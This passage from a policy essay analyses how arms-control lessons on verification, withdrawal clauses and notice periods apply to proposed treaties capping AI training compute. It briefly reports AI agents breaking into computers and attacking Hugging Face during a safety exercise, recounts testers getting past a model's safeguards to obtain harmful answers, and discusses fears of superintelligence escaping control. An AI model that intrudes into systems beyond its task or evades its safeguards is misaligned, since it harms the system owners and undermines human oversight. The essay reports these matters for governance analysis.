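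Coe and Vaynman's third case is Iraq after 1991. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it no longer had weapons programmes to hide, because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The suspicion had some basis, as American newspapers reported in January 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. Without full access, inspectors could never prove that the programmes had ended, which Coe and Vaynman count among the causes of the 2003 war. Iran now makes a similar complaint about targeting.

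Other scholars consider domestic politics the greater obstacle, citing legislators who reject any agreement with a rival. Coe and Vaynman reply that such legislators have influence because the trade-off between transparency and security usually keeps monitoring too weak to satisfy them. That explanation doesn't seem to fit the ABM Treaty, whose American opponents wanted missile defences no matter how well satellites could monitor compliance.

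The trade-off helps explain the kind of monitoring each treaty had. Each superpower could count the other's missile defences by satellite. INF inspectors visited bases that were about to lose their missiles, so there was less to protect. Open Skies negotiators limited how sharp the photographs could be. The theory explains why states accept or refuse a particular kind of monitoring better than it explains why they later leave a treaty.

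### Counting verification across many treaties

The seven cases are too few to show whether the link between inspection and treaty survival is weak in general. In June 2024 the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, released a database of arms control agreements since 1817, which it enlarged a year later. In April 2026 about 60 researchers, students and arms control professionals spent two days analysing it.

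Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight: verification by an independent body, self-reporting by states, consultation only, and none. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Seventeen agreements with independent verification date from the 1990s and none from the 2000s.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues scored 31 agreements on verification from 0 to 100. The score combines the number of checking mechanisms, how deep inspectors' access goes, whether inspections start automatically, how much of a weapon's life they cover, who inspects, and whether the agreement provides for satellites. The researchers chose the weights themselves, giving the most weight to the number of mechanisms and depth of access. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14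 points higher on average, with many exceptions.

| Agreement | Verification score | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | 56.84 | Expired in February 2026 |
| INF | 53.74 | Ended in 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 | The United States left in 2018; UN sanctions returned in 2025 |
| Open Skies | 36.47 | In force without the United States and Russia |
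| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | In force |
| Antarctic | 17.35 | In force |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 | In force |

The four highest-scoring treaties in the table have all ended or broken down, while the three lowest-scoring are still in force. However, START I ended on its planned date, and the three lowest-scoring treaties restrict things that few governments have wanted to do openly. Russia also secretly ran a large biological weapons programme inherited from the Soviet Union while belonging to the convention that bans such programmes, so a treaty's survival is weak evidence of compliance.

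*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examines who carries out the database's 99 verification mechanisms. In two-party agreements, the parties inspect each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms. In larger agreements, an international body carries out nearly half. Such bodies account for 21 per cent of all mechanisms but 9 of the 13 that deal with challenges, which fits the need for a judge whom the accused cannot dismiss as an enemy. Thirteen is a small number, though, and the sources disagree on how many treaties contain the 99 mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues count 31, while Leklem and Maheshwari count 33.

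Strict verification might deter some states from joining an agreement. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues (2026) studied states that sign agreements but fail to ratify them. They found no statistically significant link between the number of such states and the number of verification mechanisms, though stricter agreements tended to have slightly fewer. They suspect that domestic politics matters more. Their measure excludes states that never signed because they objected to inspections.

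*Who Watches the Watchers*, a separate hackathon analysis of the 128 agreements, finds that inspectors' powers and members' burdens rise together, but members' power to contest a finding does not rise as much. It argues that lopsided systems do not last, and cites India's refusal to join the NPT. But the NPT is the most lopsided of the seven treaties and has outlasted most of them.

None of these analyses tests whether verification makes a treaty last longer, and adding each treaty's lifespan to the data would not settle the question. The scores measure the verification a treaty's text permits, so the INF Treaty keeps its high score for the years after 2001, when inspections had ended. The most thoroughly checked agreements also tend to be between two nuclear rivals, date from the same few decades and limit weapons that both sides valued. Any of these factors could shorten a treaty's life,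 however well it was verified.

Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that governments insist on intensive verification when they expect to be deceived, and settle for light monitoring when they already have an informal understanding. If so, the heavily inspected treaties were riskier from the start. Comparing their survival rates with those of lightly monitored treaties would make inspection look harmful, even if it had kept some treaties in force for years.

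## Withdrawal and duration clauses for AI agreements

Researchers who draft AI agreements have borrowed most of their exit clauses from arms control. No treaty yet limits how capable an AI system a state may build. According to the US Treasury secretary, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The only exit terms to examine are therefore in researchers' drafts.

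### Exit terms in the drafts

Companies train AI models by running huge numbers of calculations on specialised chips, and more calculations have generally produced more capable models. Several draft agreements therefore cap the number of calculations that anyone may use to train one model. Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed an early version in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*.

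The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until someone can build it safely. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. States would also have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities.

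The agreement would have unlimited duration. A state could leave if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests, the same formula as in the ABM Treaty, but it would have to give 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to help the others certify that it "will be unable to develop, train, post-train, or deploy dangerous AI systems". It would also have to place its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under control approved by the coalition's Executive Council or "render them permanently inoperable". After leaving, it could still face "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes, if credible evidence showed that it was trying to build superintelligence.

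The treaty text published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has almost the same exit article. The version on the book's website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, differs mainly in the name of the supervising body. Its drafters call the text illustrative and write that they are "not well-versed in international law".

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper for a July 2026 workshop, Finke (2026) recommends an agreement that ends after five years. A new organisation would spend that time drafting the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The exit clause is one sentence: "Individual withdrawal based on extraordinary events is possible with 4 months' notice."

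Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty with no fixed term, under which a pause would begin only when government AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. A withdrawal clause would be hard to write for such a treaty. Members would give up little until the pause began, so a government that saw the judgement coming could give notice first and escape most of the pause. To prevent this, the notice period would have to be longer than the time between the first warnings and the institutes' decision.

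### Conditions for relaxing the limits

Arms control treaties usually include terms for a state to withdraw if the treaty no longer serves its interests, but not criteria for deciding when the treaty has achieved its purpose. Finke surveyed nine international agreements, including the NPT, the ABM Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none specified conditions for ending the agreement altogether. An AI agreement needs such conditions more than a ban on nuclear weapons does, because most supporters of an AI agreement eventually want the benefits of advanced AI.

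Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They would also need to agree on which methods work for superintelligence. States would need strong controls against misuse and an international project, monitored by all of them, to develop AI cautiously. The draft leaves the details open, and any amendment needs the agreement of every member of the Executive Council, which would initially consist of only the United States and China.

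Finke grades seven kinds of condition by four criteria. In the order Finke ranks them, these are accuracy (how well the condition tracks the real level of risk), sovereignty (how much freedom it leaves each state), verifiability (how clearly members can tell whether it has been met) and precedent (how well similar terms have worked before).

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
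|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions written later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

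Only progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, scores high on accuracy, but it is also the hardest condition to write down. Finke describes an AI system whose safeguards were attacked by paid testers for about 3,000 hours, without any tester getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people got harmful answers to all ten within five days. A treaty that had used the first test as its condition for relaxing limits would have relaxed them too early.

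Two of the conditions that are easier to check can be manipulated. A company or state that wanted to keep the limits could cause AI incidents on purpose. If ending the limits required a global project that included a particular state, that state could keep them in force by refusing to join.

Finke therefore recommends writing the conditions later, as was done with the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Its members committed mainly to research, then agreed on binding controls two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would instead impose the limits immediately and leave only the conditions for later, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins. This order also makes the consequences of failing to agree worse. If the ozone negotiators had failed in 1987, they would have gone without new controls, whereas members under Finke's plan would lose limits already in force.

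### Why Finke chose four months

Finke assumes that NATO's members and China sign the agreement but some other countries do not. The danger is that one of those countries obtains enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit and starts to build a data centre to house them. A member should be able to leave the agreement before that country catches up.

The time the outsider needs depends mainly on construction. According to data from the research group Epoch AI that Finke cites, the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, and the fastest completed construction of any leading AI data centre took about four. The notice period should match the shorter time. Finke adds that four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied.

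Four months would not be unusual, judging by the percentile, but that does not mean it would be long enough. Most of those agreements have nothing to do with weapons or fast-changing technologies. Finke also acknowledges that the four-month figure would need revising if builders became faster, or if members could monitor outsiders' chips and detect a new programme early.

By Finke's reasoning, the notice period needs an upper limit to protect a member that wants to leave, whereas Scher and colleagues want a lower limit to protect the members that stay.

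### A test for notice periods

A notice period protects the remaining members if

N + B ≥ R,

where *N* is the notice period, *B* is the leaving state's breakout time and *R* is the time the others need to respond. For AI, breakout time is the time to build a data centre, if the state lacks one, plus the time to train the model.

Training time depends on the number of chips. A training run of 10²⁷ calculations would be a thousand times the limit in MIRI's draft. A state with 250,000 chips, each performing 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second (about half the rated speed of an H100), would finish it in 10²⁷ ÷ (250,000 × 5 × 10¹⁴) = 8 million seconds, or about three months. In *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an October 2026 article in Mint, researchers who propose a pause similarly estimate that training models well beyond today's best would take hundreds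 of thousands of chips for months or years.

Assume also that the others need nine months to respond, two to confirm what the leaving state is doing and seven for sanctions and a chip embargo to take effect. A state that must first spend 12 months building a data centre has a breakout time of 15 months. With Finke's four months' notice, the others have 19 months, which is more than enough. A state that already has the data centre has a breakout time of three months, so even with the notice the others have only seven months, two fewer than they need.

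This calculation assumes that the withdrawing state does nothing until its notice period ends. But a cap on training does not stop it from building a data centre, so it could start construction the day it gives notice.

| Leaving state | Months until the model is ready, with 4 months' notice | With 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 12 months to build, and starts after the notice period | 19 | 27 |
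| Takes 12 months to build, and starts on the day of notice | 15 | 15 |
| Takes 4 months to build, and starts on the day of notice | 7 | 15 |
| Already has the data centre | 7 | 15 |

If the others need nine months, four months' notice is too short in the last two rows, while 12 months' notice is long enough in every row. A state that can build in four months is no slower than one that has already built, because it can finish construction during the notice period.

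The United States and China, whose exit would do the most damage, already have large data centres, so they are in the last row. Other states would also get the least warning in that case. Satellites can photograph a building site for months, but a finished data centre may look much the same from outside whether it is used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model.

Breakout time would also shrink as training methods improved. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of calculations needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued under a cap on calculations alone, the three-month run would take about a month after one year, ten days after two and nine hours after five. Progress would probably slow if nobody could run large experiments, so nine hours is an extreme figure. But a government could not count on breakout time to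 make up for a short notice period. MIRI's draft would restrict research on more efficient training to prevent this decline, although a ban on research is harder to check than a ban on large training runs.

Nine months may also be too optimistic. The UN Security Council took 44 months to impose sanctions after the IAEA reported North Korea to it in February 2003. If the members of an AI agreement were that slow, 12 months' notice would be too short, because it would give them only 15 months to act against a state with its own data centre.

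The others could respond much faster by resuming their own training. If a rival with its own data centres took a month to decide and three to train, it would need only four months, and even Finke's clause would pass the test. The prospect of such a quick response might deter a state from leaving, much as a neighbour's ability to build a bomb helps keep states in the NPT. If deterrence failed, both states would race to build the systems the agreement was meant to prevent.

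### Two limits that conflict

Under the assumptions used so far, no notice period protects both the state that leaves and the states that stay. The remaining members need at least 9 − 3 = 6 months' notice from a state with a data centre, but a member worried about an outsider that can build in four months wants to give no more than four. If the agreement required 12 months' notice, a government that believed an outsider was about to overtake it would have a strong reason to break the agreement instead of waiting.

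Negotiators could close this gap by slowing the outsider. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC uses. In a reply to critics, MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing could deter and detect projects in countries that had not joined. If so, members would have less reason to want a quick exit. The argument is weaker if China is outside the coalition, because China designs and makes some of its own AI chips.

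They could also let the others respond faster by agreeing on sanctions before anyone leaves, so that an embargo would start automatically if a state gave notice and kept its chips. None of the drafts goes quite this far. MIRI's lists sanctions among the measures members may take, but its Executive Council would still have to decide whether a state had broken the agreement.

Lengthening the leaving state's breakout time would help most, and this is the purpose of the duty to give up chips.

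### What the record suggests about fixed and unlimited terms

A five-year term would make signing easier. Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, and a state that doubts the danger risks less by accepting limits for five years than by accepting them permanently. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough.

The main weakness of Finke's plan is that the limits end unless the members agree to keep them. New START lapsed this way in 2026, when its two members were on bad terms. An AI agreement among NATO's 32 members and China would need all 33 governments to agree to renew it, and any of them could demand a concession in return. Finke suggests letting a smaller group of members decide instead. Finke also notes that AI companies expecting the limits to end could prepare to expand, and that interest groups could focus their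 lobbying on the renewal date.

The NPT used a safer version of the same idea. Its members were due to vote after 25 years on how long to extend the treaty, but they could not choose to let it lapse. The states without nuclear weapons still used the deadline to win political promises. Members of an AI agreement could likewise vote every five years on how strict its limits should be, with the existing limits staying in force if they failed to agree.

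Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships of five powers. That treaty let nobody leave before the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. The treaty is better evidence that a ban on leaving can hold for a fixed period than that it can keep states in afterwards.

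An unlimited term avoids a renewal deadline, but it did not save the ABM or INF treaties. Having to give notice and take the blame did not deter the United States from announcing its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2001 and the INF Treaty in 2019. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the INF case in a footnote. Their draft agreement, like both treaties, starts with two essential parties, and it would probably end if either left.

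MIRI's draft handles changing technology better than the ABM and CFE treaties did. A technical body could update definitions and training limits unless a member of the Executive Council objected, and in an emergency its director could change key limits for up to 30 days without the council's approval. Members would not have to renegotiate the whole agreement each time chips or methods improved. However, if one of the two powers came to believe that AI had become safe to develop and the other vetoed relaxing the limits, the first could only accept the veto or leave. It would be more likely to leave than a state that could cite agreed conditions, which is a reason to combine MIRI's unlimited term with conditions like Finke's.

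### Making a leaving state give up its chips

North Korea left the NPT with its reactor and plutonium intact. MIRI's draft addresses this problem by requiring a state to give up the chips and equipment it would need to break out before it leaves. Scher and colleagues write that this requirement goes beyond any withdrawal clause they could readily find. They estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. A single state that gave up its own chips could recover sooner if it could buy or make new ones, but even two years would be far longer than the three months in the test.

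The duty works only if the leaving state obeys it or the others can force it to. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a state's chips are worth 100 to it. By leaving lawfully, it loses all 100. By breaking the agreement and keeping the chips, it loses 20 through blame if the others do little, and 300 if they impose heavy sanctions. It will prefer to break the agreement unless it thinks the chance of heavy sanctions is above 80/280, or about 29 per cent. A strict exit clause could therefore lead states to stop complying without formally leaving, as Russia did with the CFE Treaty and Iran is doing now.

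An inspection body could not compel a state to hand over its chips. Wasil, Reed and colleagues point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that the IAEA cannot compel states either. MIRI's draft relies on member states to act, and allows military strikes as a last resort. The threat of strikes might be credible against a small state, but bombing American or Chinese data centres would risk a war between nuclear powers.

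If the United States or China decided to leave, it could also spend its notice year vetoing inspections on its own territory. The Executive Council must approve short-notice inspections of suspected sites by consensus, and the withdrawal article does not suspend a departing state's seat. Negotiators could fix this by taking away a state's vote on such inspections once it gives notice.

Scher and colleagues list stronger measures that the draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips. Members could require new chips to carry locks that need regular approval from several governments, so that a departing state's chips would stop working when the others withheld approval. States could also put their main data centres in third countries, which could seize them if a member left.

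Each of these would make the threat easier to carry out, because the remaining members would not have to enter the leaving state's territory. Governments would also fear that a rival could switch off their chips during a crisis unrelated to AI, and by then hospitals, banks and armed forces might depend on them. Locks that need approval from several governments seem less dangerous, because no single government could turn the chips off. However, they would cover only new chips, and the leaving state would still have its old ones.

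Researchers writing in Mint propose a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train new models and make only chips that run models already approved. States would gradually retire the old training chips. A state that left after that would still have data centres but no chips that could practically train a new model, so its breakout time would depend on how quickly it could restart production of training chips. Until states had retired the old chips, though, the agreement would be as easy to break out of as a simple cap, so its first years would be the most dangerous.

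## What an AI agreement would offer its members and whether compliance could be checked

Governments are unlikely to join an AI agreement unless they benefit from membership and can tell whether other members are complying. The United States and China, whose membership matters most, are talking about AI risks but have announced no negotiations on limiting AI development.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

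Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led the first round of an official AI dialogue in September, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. They scheduled the second round for 27 November. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September, both governments announced "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

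The channel will help only if both sides agree on when to use it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger would be an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on its own) breaking into computers in either country. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models did this in July when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Triolo adds that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents. Public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

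The two presidents' understanding on military AI is also vague. Bessent said it would stop AI from acting autonomously in "major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the governments have not explained how they would monitor compliance or decided which operations count as major. President Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

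It is unclear whether Trump would accept a limit on AI development. According to VOA, he has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said that he and Xi both want regulations. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the US-China relationship can support. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

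In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the pace needed managing, according to the news agency ANI. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, external auditors and board oversight, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no Chinese company signed it.

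### Two rivals and a lead to protect

A US–China limit on AI development would share the main weakness of the ABM and INF treaties, because either government could end it by leaving. Both countries' armed forces want the technology. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army hopes to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. AI also changes quickly, and support for a limit could weaken if researchers in one country believed they had found a safe way to build stronger systems. American support for the ABM Treaty had similarly weakened further by the time interceptors began to work.

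An AI limit might be harder to negotiate than the ABM Treaty or the INF Treaty. Neither superpower had an effective national missile defence in 1972, and the INF Treaty left both with no missiles of the banned kind. In AI, McGuire says, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A freeze would preserve the American lead, so China has a reason to refuse it. The United States would be reluctant to accept a limit that let China catch up first. AI companies would also lose sales under a limit and can lobby against it, whereas missile defences earned their owners no money.

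The strongest argument against the comparison is that missile defences could not escape their owners' control, whereas many researchers fear that a superintelligent system could, and that this would affect every country, whoever built it.

### How fear of losing control changes the payoffs

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a state gains 10 by building superintelligence alone, loses 10 if only its rival builds it, and loses 2 if both race. If there is no danger of losing control, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does.

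Suppose one state racing alone has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, and two racing states have a 20 per cent chance because they cut corners. Suppose also that a loss of control lowers every state's payoff by 90.

| This state's choice | Rival keeps the limit | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| No danger: keep the limit | 0 | −10 |
| No danger: race | 10 | −2 |
| Danger: keep the limit | 0 | −22 |
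| Danger: race | −5 | −19.6 |

With the danger included, a state does best by keeping the limit if its rival does, and by racing if its rival races. It should keep the limit if it thinks its rival is more than about 32 per cent likely to do the same. An agreement on these terms would be self-enforcing once both governments had that much confidence in each other, and verification would help them gain it.

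This result depends on what governments believe. A government that puts the danger of racing alone at 5 per cent expects to gain 5 by racing, so it would cheat. With these payoffs, racing alone is worthwhile unless a government thinks the danger is above 10 per cent. Washington would also need to know what Chinese leaders privately believe, and their public statements about safety are weak evidence of that.

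Sceptics argue that China would cheat whatever it promised. They can point to the September 2015 agreement between Xi and President Obama that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its companies. Security researchers saw fewer Chinese intrusions over the next year, although the decline had begun before the agreement. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the agreement's bounds. The 2015 agreement had no verification and no penalties, so it is stronger evidence against unchecked promises than against limits that inspectors can verify.

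China has its own reasons for doubt. The United States left the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and the Iran nuclear deal, each time under a later president than the one who had made the agreement. American officials also describe their lead in AI as protection. Bessent called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, so he would see a treaty that shrank the lead as a loss of security.

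### Chips as a reason to join

If members of an AI agreement sold advanced chips only to one another, this restriction could encourage countries to join, as the trade ban did for the Montreal Protocol. In Barrett's tipping model, such a restriction makes membership more valuable as more suppliers and customers join.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October that American chips would provide about 65 per cent of China's AI computing through the end of 2027, according to HK01's *黃仁勳國會作供、美國警告在華營商風險* (2026). Chinese companies rent nearly half of that computing from data centres abroad, so rented American chips provide roughly 30 per cent of China's total. The United States could cut off the rented computing quickly, but chips already in China would keep working. In November the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence for data centres outside China to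 rent American chips to Chinese companies.

If China lost all its American computing power, it would keep 35 per cent of its total. If training efficiency kept rising threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues report, its companies would need just under a year to make up the loss. Companies elsewhere would be improving too, so China would remain about a year behind where it would otherwise have been. That delay would matter, but a government that feared permanent American dominance might accept it.

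Members of the Montreal Protocol dropped their trade restrictions against any country that met its controls. The United States, by contrast, already withholds its best chips from China to protect its lead, whatever China does about safety. Joining an AI agreement would give China access to more chips only if Washington offered to sell them, and China might not want them. Bessent says the most advanced chip China may buy is Nvidia's H200, and that China has ordered few while it develops its own.

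Chips would also be a risky reward because a cheating state needs them, and every chip sold to a member would shorten its breakout time. The Montreal Protocol's members did not face this problem for long because they were phasing out the chemicals they traded.

Amodei has asked Congress to pass three bills restricting China's AI development, according to HK01. They would ban exports of the most advanced chips to China, require exported chips to confirm their location, and press American allies to match US controls on chip-making equipment. Amodei justifies the bills partly as a way to manage the pace of AI. A longer lead could let American companies slow down without being overtaken, but the bills would give China less reason to believe that cooperation would be rewarded.

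The comparison with Montreal works better for countries that make no advanced chips. If the United States, its allies and China all refused to supply non-members, those countries would have nowhere else to buy chips, and joining would probably be their best choice.

### Privileges for the leading states

An agreement modelled on the NPT would let the United States and China keep their most advanced AI programmes, while other states renounced such programmes and accepted inspections in return for AI services. The two countries might find this easier than limiting each other's programmes. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on the NPT at the height of their rivalry because neither wanted more states to have nuclear weapons.

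The NPT could define its privileged members as the states that had exploded a nuclear device before a set date, because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. AI capability increases by degrees, so any cut-off would be open to dispute. States without nuclear weapons could also keep their nuclear power stations under the NPT, but an AI model that helps a company write software may also help an army find weaknesses in an enemy's computers. States outside the privileged group in an AI agreement would therefore give up more than the NPT's non-nuclear members did. They have also seen the five nuclear-weapon states fall short of their promise on disarmament, so they would probably want firmer terms.

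It would be hard to keep the leaders' models from spreading. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, are a computer file that can be downloaded, unlike enriched uranium. Some American and Chinese companies publish their models' weights for anyone to use.

The states a treaty privileges could also be the source of the danger. The attack on Hugging Face came from a model built by a leading company in the country that leads in AI. If the main risk is losing control of AI, a treaty that lets the most capable states continue developing it would leave most of that risk in place. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by applying its cap to every member and giving the United States and China special status only in its Executive Council.

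### Agreeing before anyone has the capability

The Antarctic Treaty suggests that states should agree on AI limits early, because they can accept a ban more easily before they know who would profit from breaking it. No state has superintelligence, and none can be sure that it would be the first to build it or that it could control it. If states banned it now, they would also have nothing to dismantle.

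Governments already have a good idea who is likely to win the race to superintelligence, but they were much less certain who would gain from Antarctic minerals. The United States would give up more than most by joining a treaty. The work that leads to superintelligence is also already profitable, whereas nobody was about to drill for oil in Antarctica when governments agreed to the mining ban. A treaty would have to stop companies partway through this work, and nobody knows at what point it becomes dangerous.

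The Antarctic comparison suits narrower promises better. Governments would give up little by agreeing to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions if none of them wants to hand those decisions over. The promise could become valuable later if faster weapons made delegation tempting, although outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a human still made the decision.

### How inspectors could check a limit

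Wasil, Reed and colleagues divide ten verification methods into those that require nothing from the state under suspicion, those that require access to its sites, and those that require changes to its chips.

A state can look for large data centres in other countries without their permission. A chip like Nvidia's H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts once cooling and other equipment are included, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, enough for a small city. Satellites can spot the cooling equipment and power lines at such sites, and analysts can compare the sites with the ones those countries have declared. The method fails for small sites. A group of 16 chips, the size at which monitoring would begin under MIRI's draft, uses about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as ten electric kettles.

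Inspectors would have to check smaller sites by counting chips. Manufacturers would register each chip's serial number, and owners would have to show inspectors any chip they asked to see. If a state declared a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 elsewhere, inspectors who picked 300 of the declared chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of choosing at least one missing chip.

Whether 10,000 missing chips matter depends on the limit. If each performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, together they could exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ calculations in a little over two days. A run of 10²⁷ calculations would take them more than six years. Enforcing a very low limit therefore requires almost perfect accounting, while a higher one can be enforced even if some chips are missing. Inspectors would also have to trace chips sold before the register began. The US government is already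 investigating possible smuggling, according to Mint.

Inspectors would also need to know what the declared chips were doing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of the training run, and inspectors would check that copies from a sample of chips matched those records. Inspectors could also visit data centres to count the chips and examine how they are connected, since training a large model normally requires very fast links between thousands of them.

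Employees could report what inspectors missed. As a made-up example, if 500 people knew of a secret project and each had a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be about 92 per cent. If fear of punishment cut each person's chance to 0.05 per cent, the chance of any report would fall to about 22 per cent. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, but no senior scientist defected and described it until Vladimir Pasechnik did in 1989, about fifteen years after it began to expand. Whistleblowers would therefore be more useful in the United States than in China, where secrecy laws would further discourage reporting.

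### What is ready and what would take years

The 2025 Oxford Martin School report *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, finds that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, although the more demanding ones would take substantial preparation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 report by Scher and Thiergart, surveys verification methods for three sample policy goals. It concludes that many ideal technical solutions do not exist yet, but that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often take their place.

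*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, gives the most detailed scheme for checking compliance. The scheme has six largely independent layers: security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to the chips, and three methods that depend on people, including whistleblower programmes. A cheating state would have to defeat several layers at once, but many of the technologies have not been built or tested against determined attackers.

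| Method | What it could reveal | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and electricity data | Large undeclared data centres | Available now |
| Chip register and spot checks | Missing chips | Needs no new technology, but needs manufacturers' records and access |
| Visits to data centres | How many chips there are and how they are linked | Possible once states agree on access |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects | Possible now, but weak in closed societies |
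| Devices attached to chips | Whether chips are training a large model | Needs development and testing |
| Security features inside chips | What individual chips have computed | Probably years, because new chips must replace old ones |

The methods in the table that are ready mostly count things, while those that show what a chip is computing are not ready. Under an agreement signed in 2027, members could probably check how many large data centres the others had, but they could not yet tell with much confidence what went on inside those centres unless the others allowed inspectors to look closely.

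All three reports are desk studies, so nobody has yet shown that such a system works in a real data centre whose owner is trying to cheat. A joint trial in a few American and Chinese data centres would be better evidence and would not require a treaty.

### What monitors would learn

Close inspection brings back the problem that Coe and Vaynman identified in arms control generally. The better monitors can check compliance with an AI agreement, the more they may learn about the systems they inspect. An electricity meter can show that chips are busy. To tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, monitors need to see how data moves between them. To tell how capable a new model will be, monitors may need to see its code, its training data or the model itself.

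Each step exposes more information that a rival would want. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fill one terabyte, which fits on a memory card. An inspector who copied them would leave the original in place, so the owner might never know. The same data centre may also hold military plans or customers' private information. A state could refuse access to protect this information rather than to hide cheating, and its rival could not be sure which was the real reason.

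Engineers could try to build devices that report only whether a rule has been broken. The United States, Russia and the IAEA tried something similar from 1996 to 2002, when they worked on equipment to confirm that a container held weapons plutonium without revealing secret details of the weapon's design. They made technical progress, but the two governments never put the system into use. Each side would have to trust that the other had not hidden a way in the device to extract more information. This would be harder with chips, which are more complicated than a radiation detector and have many more places to hide a fault.

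### Ways around a computing limit

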